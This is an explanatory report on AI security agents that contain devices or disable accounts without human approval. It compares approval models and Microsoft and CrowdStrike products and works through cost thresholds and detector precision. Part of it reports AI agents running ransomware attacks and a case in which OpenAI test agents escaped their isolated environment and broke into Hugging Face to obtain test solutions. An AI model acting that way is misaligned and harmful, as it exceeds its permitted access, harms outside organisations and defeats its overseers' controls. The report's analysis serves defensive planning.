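# AI security agents that act without human approval: oversight and the risks of deploying them early

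## What it means for a security system to act without approval

A security agent is an AI system that investigates signs of an attack on an organisation's computers and can take defensive actions through software tools. It might cut a laptop off the network or disable an employee's account within seconds of finding evidence that an intruder controls it. Some products on sale in 2026 do this without human approval. Anyone deciding whether to allow this needs to know exactly what the system may do, who agreed to that and when, and how much that person could have known at the time. Vendors tend to use phrases about keeping humans in control that don't distinguish between these questions.

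### From log to containment

Most large organisations have a security operations centre (SOC), the team and systems that watch the organisation's computers for attacks and respond to them. The SOC collects logs, which are records of events such as sign-ins, program starts and network connections, from laptops, servers, email, cloud services and the directory that holds user accounts. Detection software searches the logs for suspicious patterns. When it finds one, it raises an alert, an automatic notice that some activity may be an attack.

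Suppose a payroll clerk's account signs in from an unfamiliar country at 3 a.m. and starts opening files on a server it has never accessed. An analyst first triages the resulting alert, deciding whether it deserves attention. The analyst then investigates whether the clerk is travelling, which machine made the connection, and what else the account has done this week. *Security Copilot in Defender* (cristinadagamah, 2026) describes analysts still gathering this context by hand and reconstructing timelines under time pressure. If the clerk is on holiday with a work laptop, the alert was a false positive, meaning harmless activity that the software judged to be an attack.

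If the evidence points to a stolen password, the analyst moves to containment, an action that stops an attack from spreading, such as disabling the account or isolating the machine. Cleanup comes later and usually takes far longer. Containment is urgent, with minutes making a difference, because intruders rarely start on the machine they are after. They use stolen credentials to move from computer to computer, which is called lateral movement, and in a ransomware attack they encrypt everything they can reach before demanding payment. But containment also does damage when the alert was wrong. For example, a clerk whose account has been disabled cannot run payroll. The blast radius is the amount of harm that one wrong action or one compromised component can cause.

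Closing an alert is also an action, even though it disconnects no one. If a system dismisses a real intrusion as harmless, the intrusion continues.

### Who approves, and when

Under per-decision approval, a person consents to each action before the agent carries it out. The agent can still do nearly all the work. CrowdStrike (2026), a large American security company, describes agents that investigate an incident, reach a verdict and prepare the response, leaving the analyst to decide whether to carry it out. The response must then wait for the analyst, who may be slow to decide on a Sunday night.

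In a looser arrangement, a person watches the agent and can step in. The agent signals what it is about to do and goes ahead unless someone objects, sometimes after a fixed delay called a veto window. This protects the organisation only if someone is watching and can understand the case in time to object.

An agent has standing authority when the organisation permits a defined class of actions in advance and the agent takes them without asking. Staff may get a notice straight away and may be able to reverse an action, but by then it has already taken effect, for example by locking out a user. Vendors often present an undo button as human control, but it is a weaker form of control than a veto because it can only shorten a mistake that has already happened.

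"Without approval" is a loose description. Somebody has nearly always approved a class of actions in advance, perhaps months earlier, by writing a policy, ticking a box or leaving a default unchanged. They may have allowed the software to disable any account that it links to an attack with high confidence. They could not know that this would one day include the account that runs payroll, on payday, while the only other person who knows the system was on leave. An administrator who grants standing authority has to forecast how well the system will judge cases that nobody has seen yet, whereas an analyst who approves one action has to judge only the facts of that case. Reading alerts carefully doesn't help with the forecast. The administrator needs a record of the system's past performance and some limit on the damage it can do.

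### From blocking rules to language-model agents

Security software acted without human approval long before language models. An intrusion prevention system inspects network traffic and drops whatever matches a written rule, such as a known malicious address or a string of bytes typical of an attack. Organisations let it do this without approving each dropped connection because anyone can read the rule, and because a wrong match usually blocks only one connection.

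Playbooks extended the idea from single connections to whole procedures. A playbook is a script that runs when a given kind of alert arrives. For a phishing email, it might look up the sender, delete every copy, and reset the password of anyone who clicked. Software that runs playbooks is called SOAR (security orchestration, automation and response). Whoever writes a playbook can insert an approval step anywhere. *Charlotte AI*, a 2025 CrowdStrike data sheet for the AI product of the same name, dismisses older playbooks as brittle. The data sheet is marketing, but the criticism has some merit, because a script covers only the cases its writer thought of, and intruders look for others.

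Agents built on large language models came next. *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) contrasts earlier software agents, which relied on predefined rules and limited pattern recognition, with ones that adapt to new situations without extensive retraining. Such an agent receives a goal in ordinary language and a list of tools, which might include a log search, a malware scanner and a command that isolates a device. The model picks a tool, reads the result and picks the next, until it reaches a conclusion or takes an action. When CrowdStrike (2025) moved Charlotte AI from answering analysts' questions to this kind of work, it marketed the product as drawing conclusions without human prompts.

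No one writes a language-model agent's sequence of steps in advance, so it can be useful against an attack that no playbook covers. This also makes it harder to approve than older automation. An administrator can read every branch of a playbook, but only the instructions and list of tools for an agent, not the paths it will take, and two runs on the same alert may differ. Attackers also write some of the model's input, so they can attempt prompt injection, which means planting text in data to make the model follow their instructions. Xu and colleagues note that many-step tool use can amplify a small compromise into the failure of a whole run.

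Real products combine model reasoning with fixed workflows. CrowdStrike's *Agentic AI for the modern SOC*, a product page from September 2026, describes both in one workspace. A customer could let a model write the verdict and keep the containment step in a script that any colleague can read.

### Microsoft Defender's automatic attack disruption

Automatic attack disruption, a feature of Microsoft's Defender suite of security products for companies, runs on standing authority, and Microsoft has documented it in some detail. It has been containing devices since at least October 2023, according to trackr.live's *Defender's Auto-Isolate Preview* (2026), a practitioner's analysis.

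Microsoft divides Defender's response to an attack into three stages. Defender first correlates signals from devices, user accounts, email and cloud applications into a single incident. A strange sign-in is weak evidence of an attack on its own, but much stronger evidence when a new mailbox rule and a burst of connections to file servers follow it. Defender then identifies which machines and accounts the attacker controls and is using to spread. Finally, it contains them while the attack is still running.

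Attack disruption combines graph models, boosted decision trees, neural networks and small language models, all built for the task. Microsoft trains and tunes them on signals from its own products, threat intelligence and past incidents. The system is a security agent in the broad sense, since it investigates and acts. It looks for attacks that Microsoft has built detectors for and chooses its responses from a short list, whereas a general language-model agent takes a goal in prose and plans how to reach it with whatever tools are available.

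| Action | Effect | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Contain device | Blocks traffic to and from a suspicious device | The other machines that run Defender, which refuse contact with it |
| Isolate device (preview) | Blocks most of the device's traffic for a limited time; its link to security services stays open | Defender's software on the device itself |
| Disable user | Suspends the account | The directory that holds the account |
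| Contain user | Temporarily restricts the account's access to protected devices and their files; the account itself stays enabled | Defender's software on those devices |

Microsoft Defender's containment and isolation have similar names but work differently. In TechRepublic's *Microsoft Defender 365*, Microsoft's Raviv Tamir calls device containment "reverse isolation" because the healthy machines do the blocking. Containment therefore works against a printer or a visitor's laptop that has no Defender software. It does little about a compromised laptop in a café with no protected machines nearby, as trackr.live points out. Isolation works there because the laptop cuts itself off. Automatic isolation applies only to end-user workstations. For the servers that check everyone's sign-ins, Defender blocks particular ports and directions of traffic and leaves essential functions running, since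 cutting such a server off entirely could stop a whole company from working. Disabling a user blocks the account itself, so it reaches further than containing the user, who may still get into services that do not pass through protected devices.

Microsoft's answer to the obvious worry about wrong actions is a number. For containment actions, Microsoft states, Defender maintains a confidence level of 99% or higher on real production data. Confidence here means the precision of the detectors:

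precision = correct detections ÷ (correct detections + false positives)

So at least 99 of every 100 detections involve a real attack. This figure is useful, but it leaves out missed attacks, so a detector that fired only once a year, correctly, would score 100%. It also counts wrongly isolating a spare laptop the same as wrongly disabling a surgeon's account, though the second could do far more harm. And because the figure describes the detector, it is not obvious how Microsoft would count a real attack during which Defender also contained an uncompromised machine.

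Microsoft sorts detections into true and false by combining machine-learning outputs, correlation across its products and classification by experts. The first two resemble the evidence that the detectors use, so the sorting could repeat a detector's error unless an expert caught it. trackr.live treats the 99% as a design target, while Microsoft presents it as a measured level, which is a stronger claim. Either way, the rate on any one network depends on what people do there, as trackr.live points out. For example, if a firm's administrators routinely log in to forty servers at midnight, a detector may mistake this for an intrusion.

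Before releasing a detector broadly, Microsoft validates it in audit mode, then deploys it gradually if it meets the company's quality requirements. Audit modes generally let a detector run on live data and record its findings without triggering the response. Running an agent this way is more broadly called shadow mode. After release, Microsoft's experts review disruption activity and watch for anomalies. Microsoft does all this testing on its own evidence, so a customer who relies on it is trusting that its own network resembles the ones on which the detector did well.

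Security staff can undo every automatic action. The incident page shows a yellow banner and labels each contained device or suspended user, and staff can release the device or re-enable the user from there. They can also pick the action from a history list and choose Undo, according to Microsoft's guide for smaller businesses. Undoing an action is quick, but the decision may take time, because Microsoft warns customers to assess the risk and complete the investigation first. An early release could hand the machine back to the attacker. A wrongly contained employee therefore waits for an investigation to finish, and the wait is longest when the SOC is busy with a real attack. Microsoft says the feature leaves security teams in complete control of investigating, remediating and bringing assets back online, all of which happen after the containment.

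Customers can exclude particular users, devices and network addresses from automatic containment. Microsoft recommends against this because exclusions make disruption less effective against serious attacks. That is true, and a company that looks at attacks as a whole would be expected to give this advice, but the owner of one irreplaceable machine has different risks to weigh. trackr.live recommends excluding a short list of assets, such as a trading-floor workstation or a tablet in an operating theatre. It says the business side should draw up the list, since the SOC cannot judge alone which roles can bear an interruption. This practitioner advice seems better, because an exclusion list is one of the few places where an organisation can use information about its own work that is unavailable to any detector, and a short list gives up little protection.

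Customers may not notice that they are granting a security system authority to act without approval. In Microsoft Defender, an administrator assigns each group of devices an automation level, and Microsoft recommends "Full". Attack disruption still acts without manual approval at the "Semi" level, which a cautious administrator might choose expecting Defender to ask first. Only the setting for no automated response excludes a device group from attack disruption, and Microsoft discourages using it for more than a few devices. One customer had a similar problem with user accounts. In *Disable Defender for Identity Automation*, mtcsb (2024) wanted to start with detection only but found only a list for excluding users one at a time. A single forum post is little evidence of how common the problem was, but it illustrates how an organisation can grant standing authority that it was trying to withhold.

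### CrowdStrike's bounded autonomy

CrowdStrike used the phrase "customer-defined bounded autonomy" in February 2025, when it released an agent that triages alerts. The company's data sheet defines the idea as letting users decide what to automate, when, and under what conditions. By September 2026, CrowdStrike was offering a setting for each workflow that ranged from human approval of every action to fully autonomous execution.

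According to CrowdStrike, Charlotte AI takes no automated response actions by default. Customers must configure them, and the ready-made agents produce only information, summaries and recommendations. CrowdStrike's *Unleash mission-ready agents* supports this. It lists twelve agents, whose jobs include analysing malware, writing queries and ranking vulnerabilities. Even the Response Agent guides an investigation with questions and answers. None of the twelve descriptions mentions isolating a device or disabling an account.

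This restraint applies to Charlotte AI, but not necessarily to everything CrowdStrike sells. CrowdStrike's Falcon platform, on which Charlotte AI runs, also provides what the company calls automated protection and remediation.

CrowdStrike advertises over 98% accuracy for triage, but this figure is not comparable to Microsoft's 99%. It measures how often Charlotte AI's triage decisions match those of CrowdStrike's own human analysts, as the company explains in a footnote. If Charlotte AI and the analysts make the same mistake, the decision counts as accurate. The figure also covers only verdicts on alerts, so a customer who uses those verdicts to disable accounts automatically cannot tell from it how often the system will disable the wrong person's account.

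Leaving autonomous action off by default is safer on the first day, but what happens later depends on the customer. CrowdStrike's AgentWorks tool lets a security team build its own agent in plain language, on a model of its choice, and decide which actions need an analyst's approval. If the team lets the agent run without approval, it gives standing authority to a combination of instructions, model and tools that may exist nowhere else. Microsoft's customers have little control over how attack disruption works, but Microsoft has tested its detectors on a large body of production data. CrowdStrike's customers have more control over their agents but take on much of the testing.

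### What runs alone in late 2026

Microsoft Defender's attack disruption feature acts without human approval. According to Microsoft's product feed, *defender news* (2026), it disrupts about 68,000 attacks a month and stops a ransomware attack in 30 seconds on average. At that volume, even a 1% error rate would mean hundreds of wrong actions a month. Defender can now also disable compromised GitHub accounts, and support for Okta and Amazon cloud accounts is in preview.

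Microsoft's language-model agents have less freedom. Microsoft Perception, a system of cooperating agents that uses both frontier models and Microsoft's own, left preview in November 2026. Kovacs (2026), in *Microsoft Takes Perception Agentic Security Platform Out of Preview*, lists four defensive agents and a reconnaissance agent as generally available. Microsoft (2026) reports that the Triage Agent can handle about 80% of the alerts in a typical Defender queue. Customers can have it start before an analyst opens the alert. A companion agent reconstructs the attack and recommends containing an account or isolating a device, but does not carry out either action. Microsoft says Perception asks for approval before "critical" actions, which it calls "high-impact" elsewhere on the same page. Neither term is precise, and Perception presumably takes lesser actions without asking. TechRepublic's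 *Microsoft Project Perception Enters Public Preview* notes that customers will have to determine for themselves which actions need approval.

Microsoft lets the system with narrower abilities do more without approval. Microsoft does not state this as a principle, but the arrangement makes sense because a company can test a fixed detector with a fixed response on past attacks far more easily than it can test an agent that plans its own steps.

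Microsoft's vulnerability shielding, announced the same month and still in preview, makes the boundary harder to draw because the same control needs a person's approval before an attack but not during one. It protects machines that have a known flaw and no patch yet by limiting who can connect to them and tightening permissions. Before an attack, an agent proposes a shield, simulates it against 90 days of real activity to show what it would interrupt, and waits for a person to approve it. During an attack, Defender applies shields by itself under standing authority.

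Shielding during an attack is part of attack disruption and is on by default, though customers can exclude devices or switch it off. It goes beyond the older options of containing and disabling because Defender tailors each restriction to the flaw and the machine. A customer who accepted attack disruption in 2024 and has not checked the settings since may now be running a system with wider powers than the customer agreed to.

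## Deciding whether waiting costs more than a wrong action

The usual reason for giving a security agent standing authority is that intruders can now spread faster than a person can read an alert, check it and respond. The evidence for this is good for some attacks and some actions, but it justifies less autonomy than vendors tend to claim. A short calculation helps to work out how much autonomy it does justify.

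### How fast intruders spread

Breakout time is how long an intruder takes to move from the first machine they access to another. CrowdStrike (2026) reported that criminal groups averaged 29 minutes in 2025, 65% faster than the year before, and that the fastest took 27 seconds. In one intrusion, the attackers began copying data out within four minutes of getting in. Some thieves don't need to reach a second machine. In August, CrowdStrike (2026) described a group that breaks into companies' single sign-on accounts and steals from the online services those accounts can access. In one incident, the group was stealing data less than five minutes after taking over an account.

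Palo Alto Networks' incident-response team, Unit 42, also found that attackers are getting faster, though the times it measured were longer. Across more than 750 cases, the fastest quarter of intrusions reached data theft within 72 minutes, down from 285 minutes a year earlier, according to KBI.Media's *Palo Alto Networks Unit 42 Releases Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026).

Some criminals specialise in breaking in and then pass their access to a second group, which steals data or plants ransomware. The median time to this hand-off fell from more than 8 hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, according to *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), a report from Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. It fell because the first group now often installs the second group's malware during the original break-in. The 22 seconds is therefore the time until the second group has access, and the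 damage comes later. Hand-offs occurred in only 9% of Mandiant's 2025 investigations, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

These times are measured from when the intruder gets in, but defenders start responding only when an alert arrives, so they have less time than the figures suggest. A mean of 29 minutes also doesn't show how many intruders need less than five, and those cases matter most here. Once a ransomware operator is ready, encrypting hundreds of devices can take only minutes, as TechRepublic noted in 2023.

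### Attacks run by AI agents

AI agents are less limited than human intruders, who tire and can attend to only a few machines at once. In the second half of 2026, several companies documented attacks that agents carried out mostly or entirely on their own. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent ran a full ransomware attack solo, Sysdig says*, describes an agent that planned and executed a ransomware attack with no human directing it, a case the security company Sysdig named JadePuffer. Four months later, Google announced what it considered the first fully automated AI cyberattack, by Russian-speaking hackers using a system called exploit_agent. The two companies evidently define full automation differently, and both sell security products. Other attacks combine human and AI work. Baciu, in *3AM Hits European Schools*, analyses a ransomware operation in which a person carried out some parts at the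 keyboard and an AI agent ran others.

Otto (2026) reports in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* that Google's researchers also found that these tools trade stealth for speed and leave noisy traces. Those traces give the defender, human or machine, more evidence to act on.

The best-documented case is an intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Many readers will have heard about it second-hand. TechRadar's *When the attacker has no human left to catch*, an opinion piece from 25 August 2026 by a consultant at the security company Trend Micro, describes an autonomous agent that broke into an unnamed "major AI infrastructure platform" that month. The details match the Hugging Face case, but both companies involved say it happened in July.

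Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that an autonomous agent system had carried out the entire intrusion. The company did not yet know whose agents they were. Five days later, OpenAI disclosed that the agents were its own, and it published a technical report in August. OpenAI had been testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, with certain safeguards switched off. The agents escaped the isolated test environment, inferred that Hugging Face might hold solutions to the test, and broke in to get them.

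The agents gained administrator-level access across several server clusters less than 13 hours after running their first command on a Hugging Face machine. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion* (2026) reconstructs about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. METR, an independent research institute, counted roughly 700 agents in the attack, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

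Thirteen hours is long compared with the previous figures, and an analyst on duty could have stepped in at many points. But the first command ran on a Saturday. Hugging Face's post appeared on a Thursday and dated the detection to earlier that week, so the agents had probably held high-level access for a day or more before they were detected. One of the company's fixes was to page a responder within minutes of a serious alert, on any day of the week. An agent with authority to shut down the first compromised machine might have stopped the intrusion, but a person who was paged promptly might have stopped it too.

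Responders can also misjudge the evidence even when they are available to investigate, as happened at OpenAI. On 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents scanning the internal network. Responders traced the activity to a test run whose agents were using a software store as a message board and as a route into the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports this decision.

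A rule that paused any test run caught scanning the network would have stopped this one, with the loss of some computing time. It is doubtful that the rule would have prevented the July intrusion. After a second alert on 5 July, OpenAI took the compromised store offline and blocked the weaknesses it had found. It resumed the tests on 7 July, and agents reached the internet the next day.

### What a faster response cannot fix

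In *Autonomous AI Defense*, Aubley (2026) argues that it is time to take AI "off the leash" so that defenders can detect and remediate threats at machine speed. But remediation has several stages, and usually only the first, containment, is a race against the intruder. The later stages are eradication, which removes the intruder's malware, accounts and stolen credentials, and recovery, which restores systems and normal work.

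OpenAI's response followed this pattern. In the first hours of 20 July, its responders shut down six workloads that the agents had created, removed 22 administrator accounts and disabled 311 storage areas that the agents had used for messages. The company then began rebuilding the affected systems. It reported shutting down all work with the responsible model family by 23 July, but found one more copy running on 29 July. Waiting a few minutes for approval would barely have lengthened the rebuild, while a mistake made without approval could have destroyed evidence or left a way back in.

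Quick containment can still make recovery easier. Kutscher describes ransomware groups that attack backups and the systems that manage user accounts, so that the victim must either pay the ransom or rebuild. An organisation may lose its last good backup if it waits an hour. This is a reason to act quickly, but it is equally a reason to keep backups where an intruder cannot alter them, as Kutscher recommends, which carries no risk of disconnecting the wrong machine.

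In many intrusions, most of the delay comes before anyone detects the intruder. The median dwell time in Mandiant's investigations, the period an intruder goes undetected, rose from 11 days to 14 in 2025. For espionage it was 122 days. Only 52% of the organisations that Mandiant investigated found the first evidence themselves. Removing a ten-minute approval does little for a company that has had an undetected intruder for two weeks, unless the intruder starts encrypting files just as the alert arrives.

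Some other figures about speed have little to do with containment, so they give little reason to let an agent disable accounts on its own. CrowdStrike found that, among flaws with published attack code, 88% of the exploitation it observed in the first half of 2026 took place within 48 hours of the code's release, which is a reason to patch faster. Mandiant estimates that attackers now exploit flaws an average of a week before a patch exists, so even instant patching would often be too late.

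An organisation can also reduce the delay without giving an agent any authority. If alerts wait until Monday, it can pay for weekend cover. If analysts must ring a department head before disconnecting a laptop, a standing rule can let whoever is on shift do it at once. A fixed script can handle a narrow, well-understood pattern, such as a program that is rapidly encrypting files. However, round-the-clock staffing is expensive, and a small organisation without an agent may realistically have nobody to respond at 3 a.m.

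Even with better staffing, security teams cannot respond in time to the fastest attacks. Few teams will reliably investigate and act within five minutes, and none will do it in 27 seconds. The need for speed is therefore the strongest reason to let an agent act without approval when it is containing an attack that is already spreading, on machines where a mistake would do little harm.

### The probability at which acting pays

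Suppose an agent sees signs of an attack on one device. It can contain the device now or leave the decision to a person, who will judge correctly but only after a delay. Three quantities matter:

- p is the probability that the attack is real.
- L is the extra loss from waiting if it is real.
- C is the cost of wrongful containment if it is not.

Acting at once costs C when the alert is false, which happens with probability 1 − p. Waiting costs L when the attack is real, which happens with probability p. So on average:

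cost of acting now = (1 − p) × C

cost of waiting = p × L

Acting is cheaper when p × L is greater than (1 − p) × C. Adding p × C to both sides gives p × (C + L) > C, and therefore:

p > C ÷ (C + L)

If a wrong containment would do as much harm as waiting during a real attack, the agent should act when an attack is more likely than not. If waiting would do 99 times as much harm, a 1% chance of an attack is enough to justify acting.

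L is easy to overstate because it covers only the damage done between the moment the agent could have acted and the moment a person would have. A company that enters the whole cost of a ransomware attack will get a threshold that is far too low, because much of that loss may happen before the agent could act, or even if it does act.

Two of the assumptions need adjusting in practice. First, containment may fail, for instance because the attacker has already moved on. If it works only half the time, acting at once avoids only half of L, and the threshold becomes C ÷ (C + L/2). Second, people make mistakes, as OpenAI's on-call staff did in June. If analysts sometimes dismiss real attacks, leaving the decision to them causes more loss than the delay alone, so L should be larger and the threshold lower. An organisation should compare the agent with the analysts it actually has, including those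 who work nights and weekends.

The formula also requires a reliable estimate of p. If an agent gives an alert a confidence of 90%, that number can be used as p only if about nine in ten alerts with that score turn out to be real attacks.

### A worked example: a hospital group

A hypothetical hospital group has 10,000 devices. The figures below are invented and only illustrate how much the threshold varies from device to device.

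| What the agent would isolate | Cost if wrong (C) | Extra loss from waiting (L) | Act alone when p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office laptop | $500 | $50,000 | about 1% |
| Patient-records server | $200,000 | $300,000 | 40% |
| Equipment whose isolation could injure patients | $5 million | $300,000 | about 94% |

Someone whose laptop is wrongly isolated loses part of a working day and has to call the help desk. The $50,000 cost of waiting is an average. Perhaps 99 compromised laptops in 100 lead to nothing worse during the delay, and one leads to a ransomware attack that costs $5 million. With those numbers, the hospital should accept up to 100 wrong isolations for each correct one.

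Taking the records server offline sends every ward back to paper, so the hospital can tolerate only three mistakes for every two correct isolations. For the equipment, it takes about 17 correct isolations to outweigh one mistake. If the agent estimates a 30% chance of an attack on each device, it should isolate the laptop but leave the server and the equipment connected. A single threshold for the whole hospital would be wrong for at least some of these devices.

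Microsoft seems to have reasoned this way when it introduced attack disruption. Raviv Tamir, then in charge of the product, told TechRepublic in 2023 that wrongly isolating machines would significantly disrupt a customer's operations. Microsoft barred the product from acting on key systems and began with two kinds of attack: human-operated ransomware and business email compromise. Both do great damage quickly, which makes L large.

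Better staffing also changes the thresholds. If the hospital hires a night shift and the extra loss from waiting falls by nine tenths, the laptop threshold rises from 1% to about 9%, and the server threshold rises from 40% to 87%. The hospital then has much less reason to let the agent disconnect its records server without approval, though it might still want the agent to isolate laptops automatically on fairly weak evidence.

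### Why rare attacks make most detections false

A threshold of 1% sounds easy to meet. It is harder than it sounds, because nearly everything on a network is harmless.

Suppose the hospital's software checks one million events a day, of which 10 are malicious. It catches 90% of the malicious ones and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the rest. These figures are also invented, and the detector looks excellent on paper. Each day it makes 9 correct detections and about 1,000 false ones:

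precision = 9 ÷ (9 + 1,000) ≈ 0.9%

That is just below the laptop threshold, which is 0.99% before rounding. If the agent isolated a laptop after every detection, it would prevent $450,000 of losses a day but cause $500,000. If each false detection fell on a different machine, the agent would also disconnect a tenth of the hospital's devices every day. The real cost would be higher, because no help desk could reconnect a thousand laptops a day for $500 each.

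Catching more attacks would barely improve precision, which would still be only 1% if the detector found all 10. Nearly all the improvement has to come from fewer false detections. To justify isolating the records server, the software could make at most 13 or 14 false detections a day, or one per 74,000 harmless events. To justify isolating the dangerous equipment, it could make only about one every two days. Microsoft states 99% precision for its own containment actions. Reaching that level would allow about one false detection every 11 days, or one per 11 million harmless events, which means cutting the false positive rate by a factor of about 11,000.

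Real security operations face a similar imbalance on a larger scale. CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (2026) describes a team whose systems analyse 7 trillion events and produce 14 million leads, or signals worth a closer look, each day. The team sends customers about 36,000 notifications a year, roughly one for every 140,000 leads. The other leads were not all false alarms, since one attack can produce many, but an agent that contained a device after every lead would still be disastrous. CrowdStrike has software do most of the sorting and experts make the final judgements.

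The imbalance may be getting worse. CrowdStrike found that leads triggered by AI agents grew 2.5 times as fast as leads triggered by people, while intrusions rose by only about 4% over the year. A company's own AI agents can trip a detector as easily as an attacker's can. If harmless signals multiply faster than attacks, precision falls even if the detector stays the same.

Software can do much better by requiring more than one sign of an attack. Hugging Face's system, for example, flagged the intrusion by correlating several signals. Suppose the hospital adds a second detector with the same error rates and acts only when both agree. If their mistakes are independent, the hospital would act on about one false detection and 8 correct ones a day, raising precision from 0.9% to 89%. It would also miss roughly one more attack a day than with a single detector.

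It is optimistic, however, to assume that the detectors err independently. An administrator doing emergency maintenance at midnight may trigger both for the same reason. If the second detector repeats even one in ten of the first one's mistakes, 100 false detections a day remain and precision is only about 7%. A vendor that advertises many signals should therefore be able to explain how often they are wrong about the same event.

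Precision also depends on where a detector is used. In this example, one event in 100,000 is malicious on an ordinary day. Among machines that have just exchanged files with a known compromised server, it might be one in 100, and about 90% of the original detector's alerts would then be correct. An agent too error-prone for general monitoring could therefore be quite reliable inside a confirmed incident, when a few minutes matter most.

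### Where averages mislead

An agent's overall precision can hide poor performance on equipment that could injure patients. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 containments and 990 are correct. Its overall precision of 99% clears all three of the hospital's thresholds, including the 94% for this equipment. But only 20 of the containments involve medical equipment, and because such machines behave unlike ordinary computers, they account for 5 of the 10 mistakes. Precision is then 99.5% everywhere else and 75% on the equipment, so the hospital would lose heavily by letting the agent act on it.

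The timing of mistakes also matters. Two agents might each wrongly isolate 365 laptops in a year. One isolates a laptop by mistake each day, and the help desk restores it by lunchtime. The other isolates all 365 in one morning, after a routine software update that looks like ransomware. If both make the same number of correct isolations, they have the same precision, and at $500 a laptop the formula gives each a cost of $182,500. But a help desk that can restore 40 laptops a day would need more than nine days to recover from the second agent's mistakes, and whole departments might be unable to borrow a working machine until then.

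Software is prone to this kind of clustering because every copy of an agent responds to the same misleading evidence in the same way, often within seconds. Human analysts make many mistakes too, but they tend to make different ones, and an analyst who has disconnected twenty colleagues in a row will probably suspect a mistake. The harm from an agent's wrong containment depends on how many others it is making at the same time, so a single value of C cannot capture it.

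Even a correct average may be a poor guide when the possible loss is very large. Suppose the agent is 95% sure that an attacker controls a piece of equipment a patient depends on. Acting costs $250,000 on average and waiting costs $285,000, so by the formula the agent should act. The hospital would save $35,000 on average by accepting a one in twenty chance of injuring someone, a loss valued here at $5 million. An insurer with thousands of such cases might accept that risk, but a hospital that will face it once or twice has good reason to refuse, and the patient has even more reason. It makes more sense to prevent the agent from acting on such equipment than to argue over whether the threshold should be 94% or 97%.

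Waiting could also injure patients if a ransomware attack closes every hospital in the group, and a cautious administrator who thinks only about wrongful containment will underestimate L. If both choices carry a small chance of catastrophe, the hospital should look for a third option, such as blocking the equipment's internet connection while keeping its link to the bedside monitor.

### The costs nobody has seen yet

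C is the hardest number to estimate because it is an average over all the ways a wrong action can turn out, and rare, severe outcomes can dominate that average. A hospital can estimate the harm from disconnecting a typical laptop, but it cannot easily estimate the harm from a kind of failure it has never seen. For example, one of its laptops may turn out to run the only software that releases blood-test results, or the agent may respond to a failed isolation by trying something more drastic.

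A record of harmless mistakes gives limited reassurance about serious accidents. If an event has not occurred in n trials, a statistical rule of thumb says its true rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n, with 95% confidence. Suppose the hospital has seen 100 wrongful laptop isolations, all of them harmless beyond the lost work. Up to 3% of future ones could still cause a serious accident. If such an accident would cost $5 million, it could add as much as $150,000 to the average cost of a mistake, which would raise the laptop threshold from 1% to about 75%. The 75% figure is a pessimistic limit rather than a best guess, because it assumes the highest accident rate that the record does not rule out.

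After 1,000 wrongful isolations without an accident, the same calculation gives a threshold of about 24%. Few organisations will ever have such a record, and it takes longer to collect with a more accurate agent. At 99% precision, an agent would have to isolate 10,000 devices, as many as the whole hospital group has, to make 100 mistakes. The rule also holds only if future mistakes resemble past ones. A new model, a new tool or a rewritten set of instructions can make much of the old record irrelevant.

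A hospital can reduce the damage from the worst outcome even if it cannot measure how often that outcome happens. For example, it might limit the damage from any wrongful laptop isolation to $50,000 by making isolations expire quickly unless a person renews them. With that limit, the same 100 harmless mistakes would support a threshold of about 4%.

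## How automatic security tools and AI agents have failed in service

Rare, severe mistakes are the hardest part of that calculation, so past examples are useful. The public record covers conventional security software well and AI coding agents fairly well, but it contains almost nothing on language-model security agents. As of early December 2026, there seems to be no detailed public account of one wrongly isolating machines, locking accounts or deleting data at a named organisation.

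### Wrong responses in 2025 and 2026

Automatic security responses simpler than those of AI agents have misfired several times in the past two years. These failures are the closest available evidence of how a security agent might go wrong.

In April 2025, Microsoft's sign-in service, Entra ID, locked legitimate users out of their accounts at many organisations. Petri's *Microsoft Entra ID MACE Credential Revocation Tool Triggers Mass Account Lockouts* points to a newly deployed component that flagged those users as high-risk. SOCRadar reports that Microsoft traced the problem to an earlier logging mistake. The company had meant to log only information about users' refresh tokens, the data that keeps a person signed in, but for some users it accidentally logged the tokens themselves. The tokens then became invalid, which triggered alerts about leaked credentials, and these led to the lockouts.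 Apparently no step in this process checked whether anyone had stolen a token.

Office 365 for IT Pros' *An Account Blocked by MACE Credential Revocation* (2025) traces one of these lockouts through an audit log. The component acted at 05:01 UTC, about a minute after a Microsoft process had added it to the organisation's directory. The author had never heard of it, and nobody at the organisation had a chance to consider whether it should have the authority to lock accounts.

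SentinelOne, whose security software runs on its customers' computers, had two such failures in 2026. On 2 February, an outside supplier's reputation feed, which rates files as safe or dangerous, misclassified a harmless file. According to SentinelOne's *Elevated False Positive Alert Activity* (2026), the error produced extra alerts for analysts to review in several regions and triggered network quarantines that cut the connections of some customers who had enforcement switched on. SentinelOne posted its first notice at 17:10 UTC and declared the incident over at 21:00.

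The second failure began when Apple released a macOS update on 27 July. SentinelOne's Static AI engine, which classifies files, started flagging parts of macOS, including the login window and the App Store, as malware. N-able's *Known Issue* (2026) reports that this made the affected Macs unstable. A permanent fix required a new version of SentinelOne's software, so SonicWall's *Capture Client* told customers to override the default configuration in the meantime.

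Detectors can also become less accurate when people change how they work. Sophos, another security company, found that AI coding agents trigger a rule it wrote more than five years ago to catch attackers disguising their commands. When a command fails, these agents keep trying other tools, much as a human intruder would.

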